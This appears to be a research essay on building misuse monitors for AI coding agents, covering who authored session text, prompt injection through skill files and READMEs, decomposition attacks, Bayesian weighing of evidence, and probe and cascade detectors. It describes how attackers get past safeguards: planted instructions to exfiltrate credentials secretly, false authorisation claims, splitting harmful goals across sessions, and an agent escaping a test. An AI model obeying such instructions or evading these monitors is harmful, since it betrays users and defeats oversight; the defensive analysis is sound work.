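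In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. So even when a monitor correctly identifies who wrote a message, it can misjudge how much that message permits.

Leaving out tool results also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the identifier up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved changes. These facts seem to help, even though whole tool results did harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate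 on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after changes that mostly added such context.

OpenAI made a different choice for its Codex agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer that normally reads user messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action. It doesn't read the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can run read-only checks when context is missing. They report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or external uploads, and 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases.

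A head-to-head test doesn't settle which design is better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the test, which made 720 injection attempts in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with no permission checks, the average success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore came from the models rather than from what their reviewers read. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

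### Why a misuse monitor needs more

These permission classifiers mainly protect users from their agents, so a clear request from the user often counts in favour of an action. For a misuse monitor, the same request may be the best evidence of harm. A user who writes "Change the sample to work against the new target" has explicitly consented to the action, but a misuse monitor has to catch that request.

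A misuse monitor also has to read the agent's replies in the chat, even though the agent's explanations might bias it. A user can copy altered malware out of a reply as easily as out of a file. A permission classifier can ignore these replies because they don't delete files or send data anywhere.

One compromise is to show the monitor the user's messages and the agent's answers and tool calls, but replace each tool result with a few facts that ordinary software has established. These could include the type of file, whether it matches a known malware sample, and whether the agent's new text copies from it. In the adaptation session, these facts would show the monitor that a vague request led to changes in known malware. In the detection session, they would show that the alarming strings in the rule were copied from the sample. An attacker's sentences would never reach the monitor. However,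 new malware, which analysts most often need help with, wouldn't match any known sample.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) offers some indirect support for checking evidence in this way. It covers agents that misunderstand their users, such as one that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. Looking for traceable evidence that the user's request justified an action caught more of these errors than asking a model for a verdict. An action is easier to trace to a harmless misunderstanding than to a user who is hiding something, so the gain may be smaller for misuse.

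Subagents need separate treatment under any of these designs. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic runs its classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the delegation is still recognisable as the agent's choice, and again when the subagent returns its results. A misuse monitor could also make the opposite error and wrongly attribute the main agent's instruction to the user. Marking the main agent as the sender avoids this error.

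### Requests in files

Because so many false alarms start with tool results, a monitor that ignored those results would help the analyst in the detection session, but a malicious user could easily get around it. The user could put the request in a file and type only "follow the instructions in the notes". The agent would read the request as a tool result and carry it out, while the monitor would see only an ordinary message and a series of unexplained actions.

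Criminals have already put their instructions in files. Anthropic (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it. The extortionist kept operating instructions in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads as standing guidance, so the instructions applied to every interaction. The file also contained a cover story about authorised security testing. The criminals whose prompts Cisco Talos studied made the same sort of claim in the chat, and a claim of permission is no more reliable in a file.

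*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's actions should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If that user explicitly delegates to outside content ("follow this recipe"), the content can authorise actions within the scope the user gave it. A misuse monitor can apply the same rule to decide what counts as a request. If a user tells the agent to follow a file, the monitor should treat the relevant instructions in that file as part of the user's request.

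A user who tells an agent to follow a file may not know what the file contains. Developers often ask agents to set up a project by following its README, the introductory file for the software, without reading it themselves. If the README contains a harmful instruction, these users delegated to it in good faith. The monitor can still flag the resulting action as harmful, but blaming the user requires further evidence, such as a record that the user's own account created the file or added the harmful passage.

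Standing instruction files are especially hard to attribute, because they can come from the user or arrive with someone else's repository. Anthropic's classifier reads CLAUDE.md as well as the user's messages, so a rule such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier. But it ignores auto-mode settings stored inside the repository, since a repository from elsewhere could otherwise bring its own permissions. A misuse monitor could similarly use instruction files as evidence of what the agent was told to do, but never as proof that the work is authorised.

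### When the user is the victim

A monitor that ignores tool results also misses instructions that a third party has planted in them. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file, a reusable set of instructions for an agent, that directed the agent to send credentials to an outside address. The file presented this as maintenance and told the agent not to mention it to the user. If an agent followed those instructions, a monitor that saw only its actions would record the user's account as stealing credentials, even though the credentials belonged to the user.

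Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also found a project, apparently a coding test, with a settings file that could download and run hostile code when someone opened the folder. It resembled campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that lure IT professionals with technical challenges. A developer who opens such a project to take the test is innocent, but the trace could contain hidden downloads and commands that look like the developer's own attack.

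A monitor can stop a harmful action without first identifying who is responsible. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous (overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, or goals of its own) and blocks the action in every case. A misuse monitor must also handle malicious users, and blocking works for them too. That is a reason to judge the agent's actions as well as the text it received, an approach that worked far better on injection attacks in tests by Pramod and colleagues.

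If the agent tries to send stolen credentials to an outside address, the alert should stop the transfer without accusing the user. It can record the action as harmful and the person responsible as unknown until a reviewer has examined the full trace, and any decision about the account should wait for that review. The reviewer will need the tool results, because the instruction that caused the action may appear nowhere else. An operator who keeps tool results away from the real-time monitor should therefore still store them for review, where data-retention rules allow it.

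A reviewer can't excuse the user just because harmful instructions were in a file. A malicious user could write the instructions, let the agent find them and then claim to be the victim of an injection. The file's history may help. An instruction that was already in a public package when the user downloaded it suggests a third party was responsible, while one that the user added just before the session points to the user. If the history is missing, the evidence may justify stopping the action but nothing further.

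Stopping the action without accusing the user also gives a victim a reason to check for a poisoned repository, provided the message explains that the agent attempted something the user may not have requested. A message that reports only a policy violation could leave the victim disputing the block while the hostile file stays in place.

### Text planted to trigger the safeguards

Intruders supply much of what a defender's agent reads during an investigation, including the malware and the commands recorded in logs. If a monitor reacts to dangerous text regardless of who put it in the session, an intruder can plant text to make the monitor block the investigation.

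Cisco Talos warned in an August 2026 newsletter that adversaries could derail a defender's investigation this way, "either accidentally or intentionally". A refusal can slow or stop an automated investigation until a person steps in, and the intruder can use that time.

Attack data can trigger a refusal even when nobody intends it to. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* recounts how commercial providers' guardrails blocked Hugging Face's analysis of an attack. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that organisations can run themselves, and the switch delayed its response. The intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, and Talos doesn't suggest that it planted anything to provoke the refusal. Ordinary traces of the attack were enough, so an intruder who wanted to provoke a refusal might find it easy.

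Cisco Talos wants security teams to control their own guardrails and to be able to lift particular ones under authorised circumstances. That suits a company running its own model. A provider with many customers can't give them all that control, because some may be the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

The provider can apply a narrower remedy by tracking where text came from. Dangerous text in a tool result shouldn't be enough to block a session; the monitor should also require a harmful request from the user or a harmful action by the agent. Planted text could then trigger a block only if it changed the agent's behaviour. When the agent quotes the text in an incident report, a check for verbatim copying can keep the monitor from mistaking the quotation for text the agent wrote itself.

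This won't prevent refusals by the agent's own model, which has to read the planted text to do the job. But if several unrelated users are blocked or refused soon after their agents open the same file, the operator can infer that the file is a more likely cause than the users.

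## Judging a user's purpose over many steps

A monitor that has identified who added each passage to a session must still judge what the user means to do with that material. Evidence of the user's purpose builds up as the work goes on.

A sign, however alarming, is evidence of an attack only if it is more common in attacks than in honest work. For example, a sign that appears in 10% of attacks and 0.1% of honest sessions multiplies the odds of an attack by 100. The studies below don't measure these ratios for real sessions, but they show which suspicious signs honest users also produce.

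### What the user says

A user's stated task is useful mainly for comparison with their later requests. Anyone can type a harmless description, so it is weak evidence by itself. But if a user asks for a detection rule and later wants the sample to run on somebody else's network, the monitor can notice the departure from the stated task.

Claims of permission are just as easy to make, and simple ones often worked for the criminals Cisco Talos studied. Its analysis, published in August 2026, drew on prompt logs from their machines, which ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The criminals had exposed these logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The researchers found no sophisticated tricks for getting past the models' safeguards. Some users stored their claim of permission in the agent's memory, so that it applied to every later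 session.

Several of these claims conflicted with other evidence in the same session. One man was sending test emails to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. When the model objected, he said that the people were former users of his own website. The dataset names pointed to unrelated companies, but the model accepted his claim and made up an innocent explanation for the names. Another user described the work as a hacking contest while the agent was opening live surveillance-camera feeds.

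*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a controlled setting. In 400 runs with four models, all presented as authorised penetration tests, whenever a model refused, it went ahead after the authorisation was restated once.

The criminals' logs are limited as evidence because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and Cisco Talos doesn't count how often a claim failed. Some models asked for proof, such as a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope (a list of what the tester may attack), though not consistently. With one user, the agent refused to run an exploit on a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it attacked sites after the user briefly claimed to own them.

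Honest testers make the same claims because the claims are true and the agent needs the information. An unsupported claim of permission should therefore barely change a monitor's estimate in either direction. It should not be treated as a bad sign, because Campbell and colleagues found that honest defenders already meet more refusals when they state their authorisation.

A detailed claim about purpose is more useful than a vague one because the monitor can check it against what happens next. One apparently legitimate researcher in the logs was working on a private bug bounty programme. The instruction file listed the permitted hosts, the forbidden domains and the kinds of flaw that the programme excluded, and it limited the agent to tests that didn't require logging in. A criminal could write a similar file, but would then have to follow its limits or visibly break them.

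### Whose system it is

The text of a session rarely proves who owns a target, but the agent's tool calls show which systems it contacts. The operator can compare those systems with the user's stated scope or, for users with verified access, with whatever the provider has on record.

The number and variety of targets can also be evidence of misuse. Cisco Talos describes a French-speaking operator whose list held 9,180 hosts belonging to unrelated companies and individuals around the world. The hosts seem to have had nothing in common except being online and probably running the same vulnerable software. No client could have authorised a test of them all. In another case, the user acknowledged that a shared server didn't belong to the target, and the agent later tried passwords on it. This is much stronger evidence of misuse than an accidental step outside the scope, because the user knew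 the server was off limits.

Accidental steps are common, and agents seem to make them more common. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 penetration testers by experience. One tester in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network with the same authorised scope. The testers with the agent made more valid findings and reached more machines, but they also did much more out-of-scope testing.

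These were recruits in a laboratory exercise, so malice is an unlikely explanation. Yu and colleagues found that the targets the model treated as permissible could change during the test, partly because of its own exploration and partly because of what the human told it. Going out of scope is therefore weaker evidence of bad purpose than it was when a person typed every command. A monitor should check who chose the target. If the agent moved onto a neighbouring server on its own and the user called it back, the episode counts in the user's favour. If the user named the server, or saw the agent attack it and asked for more, the episode counts heavily against the user.

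### Whether the actions fit the task

Innocent work with a coding agent can produce the same actions as an intrusion. Actions are therefore not always a reliable sign of a user's purpose, even though an attacker who lies about the task still has to carry out the attack.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) examined a week of alerts from the company's security software on customers' Windows computers. Ordinary coding agents were triggering behavioural rules meant to detect human intruders. Among the rules that blocked an action, those against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of hits and those against suspicious execution for 28.8%, counted by number of machines.

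The credential rule that fires most often detects programs decrypting the passwords and other secrets stored in a browser. One cause was a popular add-on that lets Claude Code operate a web browser. In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website using a Windows tool that attackers often abuse. When the software blocked it, the agent tried several variations and then switched to a second tool of the same kind. Changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, Sophos points out, but agents now do it routinely.

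The Hacker News (2026) calls the data a narrow window on one company's customers. The figures also cover only the alerts, not the share of agent sessions that triggered one, so nobody can use them to work out how much an alert should raise the odds of misuse. The analysts didn't know each user's purpose either. They judged the browser case almost certainly benign, but they couldn't tell why Cursor, another coding agent, had tried to install a script that would run at every startup.

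A misuse monitor has an advantage here because it can also read the request and compare the agent's actions with what the task plausibly required. Downloading Python fits a request to run a Python project. Decrypting browser data may fit a request to automate a website that needs the user's login, but it doesn't fit a request to correct the spelling in incident notes. A list of dangerous commands isn't enough for this comparison because it doesn't include what the task required.

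Sometimes an outsider can't make that comparison. The security company Elastic describes a Claude Code session from July 2026 on a developer's Mac. The agent logged in to a web page through a free tunnelling service and collected figures on spending. It then opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed startup jobs to keep the tunnel running. An intruder might do all of this to keep access to the machine, but so might a developer who wanted to check a home-made dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic worked from records of processes, files and network traffic, without the user's request, which might well have settled the question. It advises analysts to write down both readings when the evidence supports both.

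An action that doesn't fit may also reveal more about the agent than about the user. Users often give an agent a goal and let it choose the method. If the agent chooses a bad method, the monitor can flag the action, but the main evidence of the user's purpose is what the user does next.

### What becomes of the dangerous material

Attackers and defenders usually want different end results. The bug bounty researcher's session and the French-speaking operator's session would both contain exploits and other people's secrets, but the researcher's agent saved each finding with the network traffic that proved it, then drafted a report. The operator's agent had instructions to collect access keys and check that they worked, and the operator had built tools for sending bulk email and checking cryptocurrency balances.

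A tester has to show that a flaw lets someone in, which rarely requires copying all the data behind it. In one operation, the agent copied the records of more than 1,300 users and prepared a withdrawal of funds. Cisco Talos judged that this went well beyond demonstrating a flaw. The monitor can check whether the user asks the agent to keep collecting data after it has enough to prove the flaw.

Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that a monitor should track what the user has obtained separately from what the user says. They reason that anyone can reword the intent stated in a prompt, whereas outputs and the effects of tool calls are harder to disguise. This seems right for an attacker who needs the agent to complete the attack, but it fails if the attacker takes a working exploit out of the session and uses it elsewhere.

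Evidence of this kind also tends to come late. One user in the criminals' logs said he was testing protection against traffic floods on his home network, and the model built the tool. His later request for help with connection problems was the first sign that the machines sending the traffic were Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of them. The model then pushed back repeatedly, but he already had the basic tool.

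### Concealment and persistence

Intruders often delete logs to hide what they did, but administrators also delete them to free disk space, and an agent may clean up files it created. The monitor should therefore check which records the agent removes and when. Deleting last year's web server logs during a clean-up job is little evidence of misuse, but deleting only the entries that record the agent's own login is hard to explain innocently.

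Security software's labels can mislead about a user's purpose. In the Sophos data, rules for detecting defence evasion were the largest group among those that recorded activity without blocking it, with 38.5% of hits. Many of those hits came from ordinary network calls, child processes and command formatting, which don't show that a user wanted to hide anything.

Authorised red teams also hide from the defenders, but they need to keep a record of their work for the client. The bug bounty researcher likewise told the agent to save every request and response as it went. A session that hides activity from the system's owner is more suspicious if it also leaves the user with no record to report.

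Persistence after a refusal is harder to interpret. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to bypass refusals as a sign of misuse. After refusals, some of the criminals in the logs restated their claims, some opened a new session partway through a task, and one moved to a model without safeguards. But honest defenders also try again after mistaken refusals, and Hugging Face switched models during its own incident response.

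How a user changes the request on a second attempt is better evidence of purpose than the fact that they tried again. An honest user might narrow the task, move it to an isolated machine or provide a document. A user who describes the same targets as a home lab, then as a client's network, then as a contest has given three accounts that can't all be true. The monitor should also separate the user's persistence from the agent's. For example, Codex kept trying to download Python although nobody had told it to get around the block.

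### When the request never mentions harm

Some harmful requests contain no suspicious claims or alarming words. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied requests that describe a series of legitimate-looking operations without stating the harm those operations would cause together. They generated about 2,200 such requests across many areas of cybersecurity and used several language models as judges to check that each one was still harmful. They then gave the requests to nine agents in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents.

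Safety varied widely between areas, so a good result on malware, for example, wouldn't guarantee a good result on network attacks. Checking each step detected significantly more harm than relying on the agent to refuse the initial prompt, but it still missed a substantial share of harmful cases. Xu and colleagues also had the agent imagine the steps it would take and their likely consequences before acting. This "dry run" provided a meaningful part of the benefit of checking every step, without executing anything.

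The results support judging a request by its consequences. They don't show that a monitor can infer the user's purpose, because the judges checked whether a request had harmful capability. A dry run might show that a script will copy passwords off a server, but it can't show whether the server's owner asked for that.

### Goals split into harmless requests

In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks split this way. Three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, assessed each piece separately and labelled about 97% of the pieces benign. The pieces were designed to look benign, so the figure mostly confirms that the design worked. It also means that a monitor reading one request at a time has almost no evidence of the harmful goal.

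Cisco Talos found attackers spreading risky work over several sessions and files. The operators of one attack toolkit, Hephaestus, divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents and gave them instructions in neutral language. No agent had the whole objective, and the researchers found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

The natural remedy is a monitor that judges each new step together with everything before it. Chen and colleagues proposed an early version in 2025, which estimates whether the user and tool messages so far, taken together, serve a harmful goal. They also assembled a dataset of split-up tasks, DecomposedHarm, and found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

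Pramod and colleagues turned that dataset into 582 harmful and 583 benign full agent sessions. The harmful tasks had a median of seven requests. They compared several monitors built on the same model, allowing each to flag at most 10% of the benign sessions. They counted a monitor's first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag well timed |
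|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole session so far, judging what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole session so far, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| User and tool messages so far, with one of Chen and colleagues' prompts | 94.4% | 13.6% |

Reading the history greatly increased the share of attacks caught, but the alarms usually came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. This is partly due to the scoring, since the monitor that judged the tasks together often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful action. Early alarms are still a concern for defenders, because legitimate work can begin with the same preparations.

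These are early results. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and the two percentages for each monitor may come from different thresholds. A monitor that flags one harmless session in ten would also be far too disruptive for most products.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, propose a more precise moment to intervene: the earliest turn at which the next answer would give the user enough to cause harm. They trained a monitor to find this turn, using attacks paired with similar harmless conversations, and report that it detected hidden intent much better than existing methods while seldom refusing harmless users. This suits investigation work because an analyst could ask many questions about a piece of malware without interruption, provided the answers together never gave them a usable attack.

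An attacker can also start a new session for every request. In Isak and Dressman's system, experts list the components each type of attack requires. A language model reads the agent's outputs in every session and marks the components it finds, and the system adds them to a permanent inventory for that user. The system raises a flag when the inventory covers enough of an attack. In a test on 336 scenarios, it caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately.

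The test covered phishing and incendiary devices, and its harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks. It gives little evidence about security professionals, who may be the hardest users for such a system to judge. Because the inventory only grows, someone who trains staff to recognise phishing could, over a year, collect a copied login page, a convincing email and hosting instructions, which would complete the list for a phishing attack without deceiving anybody. An operator who adopted the idea would probably want to keep a separate inventory for each job and exclude material that the agent only quoted from a file.

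Any cumulative monitor depends on linking related requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can weaken such a monitor by spreading requests across accounts that the provider can't connect.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these clues. Suppose one session serves an attack for every 10,000 that don't. Suppose also that malware in the files doubles the odds of an attack, that acting on a host outside the stated scope multiplies them by 50, and that deleting logs multiplies them by 20. All four figures are invented. If the signals are independent, then

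$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 2\times 50\times 20=\frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{5}.$$

| Evidence so far | Factor | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Malware in the files | 2 | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Action on a host outside the scope | 50 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Deletion of logs | 20 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

Odds of 1 to 5 mean one attack among six such sessions, so even after all three signals the user is probably innocent.

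By itself, the malware only raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the monitor ignored the files, the two actions would still bring the odds to 1 to 10, or about 9%. Without the action outside the scope, the odds would be only 1 to 250. The factor of 2 makes a visible difference at the end only because the agent's actions have already made an attack plausible.

The factors depend on uncertain assumptions. Honest testers' agents might leave the scope five times as often as the example assumes, which is plausible given the experiment by Yu and colleagues. The factor of 50 would then fall to 10, and the final odds would be 1 to 25, a probability of about 4%.

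Multiplying the factors also assumes that one signal doesn't make another more likely, either among attacks or among honest sessions. This is often false. In the Elastic case, the login, the tunnel and the startup jobs all set off alarms, but a developer who wanted to reach a dashboard from outside would have had a reason for all three, so the alarms are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

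Strictly, the factor for each new signal should take account of the signals already seen. For log deletion after an action outside the scope, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{deletion}\mid\text{attack, outside scope})}{P(\text{deletion}\mid\text{honest work, outside scope})}.$$

An honest agent that strays onto the wrong server may well try to clean up after itself. If that lowered the factor for deletion from 20 to 5, the odds would end at 1 to 20, or just under 5%. Signals can also be stronger evidence in combination than separately. Malware in a folder is weak evidence of misuse, and so is copying a file to another machine, but copying the malware to a host outside the scope is strong evidence.

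The easiest mistake is to count repeated evidence more than once. A monitor that treated each re-reading of the same malware as new evidence would double the odds of an attack at each call. After 14 calls, it would have multiplied them by 16,384 and would rate an attack as more likely than not, even if the user had only opened the file. The monitor should count the file once, however often it appears, and count ten attempts to reach the same host as one decision unless the user renewed that decision.

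## Building a detector that follows the whole session

A detector that follows a whole session has to carry evidence from early steps into later ones without counting the same malware again at every call. The two main ways to build one are to give the session's text to a second language model or to train a probe on the activations of the model doing the work. Some companies combine the two.

### A second model or a probe

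A text monitor is easy to set up and change. The operator writes the policy into a prompt, adds the session and asks for a score. The prompt can also include the user's verified access level or the hosts a permission covers. The monitor works even when another company runs the agent's model. The drawbacks are delay and cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

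A probe avoids most of that computation by reusing the activations that a language model already computes at each layer for every token. Turning them into a score takes only a little extra arithmetic, so the probe can raise an alert in the middle of an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a simple probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion.

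However, a probe requires access to the model's activations, which most customers who reach a model over the internet don't have. It is also specific to one model and one policy. If the company changes what counts as misuse, it has to relabel the training data and retrain the probe, whereas a text monitor needs only a new prompt.

Early probes were clearly weaker than good text monitors. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear probe did about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reported that probes did as well as medium-sized language models, but the task was spotting conversations where a mistake would have serious consequences, not detecting misuse. Both papers proposed using probes to choose which conversations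 to send to a monitor that uses more compute.

### Cascades

That arrangement is called a cascade. A cheap detector scores everything, and an expensive one reads only what the cheap one passes on. If the probe costs $c_p$ per exchange, the text monitor costs $c_m$, and the probe escalates a share $q$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$c_p + q\,c_m.$$

Anthropic built such a cascade to stop jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

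$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{text}}.$$

Each $z$ is a logit, a score that is positive when the detector's estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below. Suppose a harmless question about toxins gets a 2 from the probe and a −4 from the text classifier. The combined score is −0.7, so the text classifier's score outweighs the probe's false alarm. This correction is useful because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

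The system ran on a month of real traffic without blocking anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, which by itself cut the classifier's work about eighteenfold. With a more efficient classifier as well, the whole system needed about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier one that used a language model to read every exchange. The new system would have refused 0.05% of requests. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

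An older Anthropic system checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers got around it by splitting a harmful question into the return values of functions scattered through a codebase, then asking the model to put the pieces together. When a classifier checked the reply together with the prompt, the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by about half. The same trick is easier to use against a coding agent's monitor, because coding agents normally receive large codebases.

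Google DeepMind tested a different rule on requests for help with cyberattacks. With two thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the cascade does the following with a probe score $p$:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & p\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1<p<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & p\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

The language model decides only the cases where the probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a similar order for monitoring the company's own agents, with activation probes first and then a model-based reviewer.

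In a cascade, the text monitor, a language model, reads only what the probe escalates, so it can't correct the probe's misses. Malware analysts' sessions would probably be escalated far more often than the 5.5% average. Under Google DeepMind's rule, cases with very high probe scores skip the text monitor. An operator with many security users would do better to send it those cases too, since honest malware analysis may produce some of the highest scores.

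### How the Iris Cyber Probe scores a token

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, published in November 2026, is an attempt to make a probe accurate enough to use by itself. It reads the activations of Beam, the company's language model. Alfano and colleagues built the probe from three parts, with only about 350,000 adjustable numbers in total.

A feature map comes first. At token $t$, Beam's activations at one chosen layer form a list $h_t$ of 5,120 numbers, and the probe reduces it to 64:

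$$z_t = \text{GELU}\big(W\,\text{RMSNorm}(h_t) + c\big).$$

RMSNorm rescales the numbers in the list to a standard overall size. The matrix $W$ and the constants $c$ turn the list into 64 weighted sums, and GELU, a smooth function, mostly suppresses the negative ones. The 64 features are learned in training, which finds whichever combinations help to separate harmful text from harmless text.

The probe then updates its memory, a list $u_t$ of 128 numbers that starts at zero in each conversation. It uses a design called minGRU, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*. In its basic form,

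$$g_t=\sigma(W_g z_t+b_g),\qquad u_t=(1-g_t)\odot u_{t-1}+g_t\odot(W_u z_t+b_u).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each gate value in $g_t$ sets how much of one memory entry the new token replaces, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1.

The gates control how long the probe retains information. If a gate stayed at 0.001 on every token, half of the old value would be gone after about 690 tokens, which is less than one long source file. To retain a user's request across a long log, the probe has to learn to keep some gates almost shut throughout the log.

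The last part turns the memory into a score:

$$s_t=w^\top u_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(s_t).$$

Here the logit $s_t$ is a weighted sum of the 128 memory entries plus a constant, and $p_t$ is that logit converted to a harm score between 0 and 1. A logit of −4 gives a score of about 0.02, and a logit of 0 gives 0.5. The probe produces a new score at every token of the user's messages and of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers.

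In the adaptation session, this would let the probe give "get it working for the other network" a high score because of the malware before it. In the detection session, the score could stay low while the agent quotes the sample in a rule. Whether it does depends on training, since nothing in the formulas identifies who wrote a passage. Beam's activations may carry that information, but Ye and colleagues found that models often judge who wrote a passage by its style instead of its label, and a probe could inherit that mistake.

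### What other probes remember

Each activation in a language model depends on the earlier text as well as the current token, so even a probe that reads one activation at a time gets some information about what came before. Probe designs differ in what they add to this.

| Probe | What it adds to the model's own memory | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An average over recent tokens | One exchange |
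| Google DeepMind | The highest-scoring short window anywhere in the input | The whole input |
| OpenAI | A weighted average of earlier tokens, with decay | One turn |
| Reflection AI | A state of 128 numbers, updated at every token | One chunk |

The score from Anthropic's probe mostly reflects recent tokens. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alert. In use, it replaces this with a running average, which requires storing only one number. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on recorded jailbreaks that were cut off at 20,000 tokens and were not about cybersecurity, so an operator can learn little from the results about long coding sessions.

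The clearest evidence on long inputs comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in prompts filled with source code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers also tested the probes on harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous breach worked.

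| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe over the whole input | 87.88% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 3.28% |
| Attention in short windows, then the maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% |

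Averaging over the whole input fails because it dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. For example, a 100-token request makes up only one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token input. The probe Google DeepMind selected instead computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result, so a request can still be detected when it is surrounded by a lot of code.

Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer input gives the probe more chances to produce a high score. One probe that kept the highest single token for each of its 20 components caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. Even without this problem, a maximum can never fall. If a malware sample sets the highest score, that score stays the same whether the user then asks for a detection rule or an attack. A recurrent state can at least fall when the work turns harmless.

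Every detector in the table also flagged harmless security material far more often than ordinary work. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts but 6.71% of harmless security prompts. This was partly a choice, because Kramár and colleagues counted an error on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security prompt when they set the threshold. The text monitor flagged harmless security material even more often, but it missed 13.51% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 26.25% for the selected probe. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study covered only what users send, not what the model writes.

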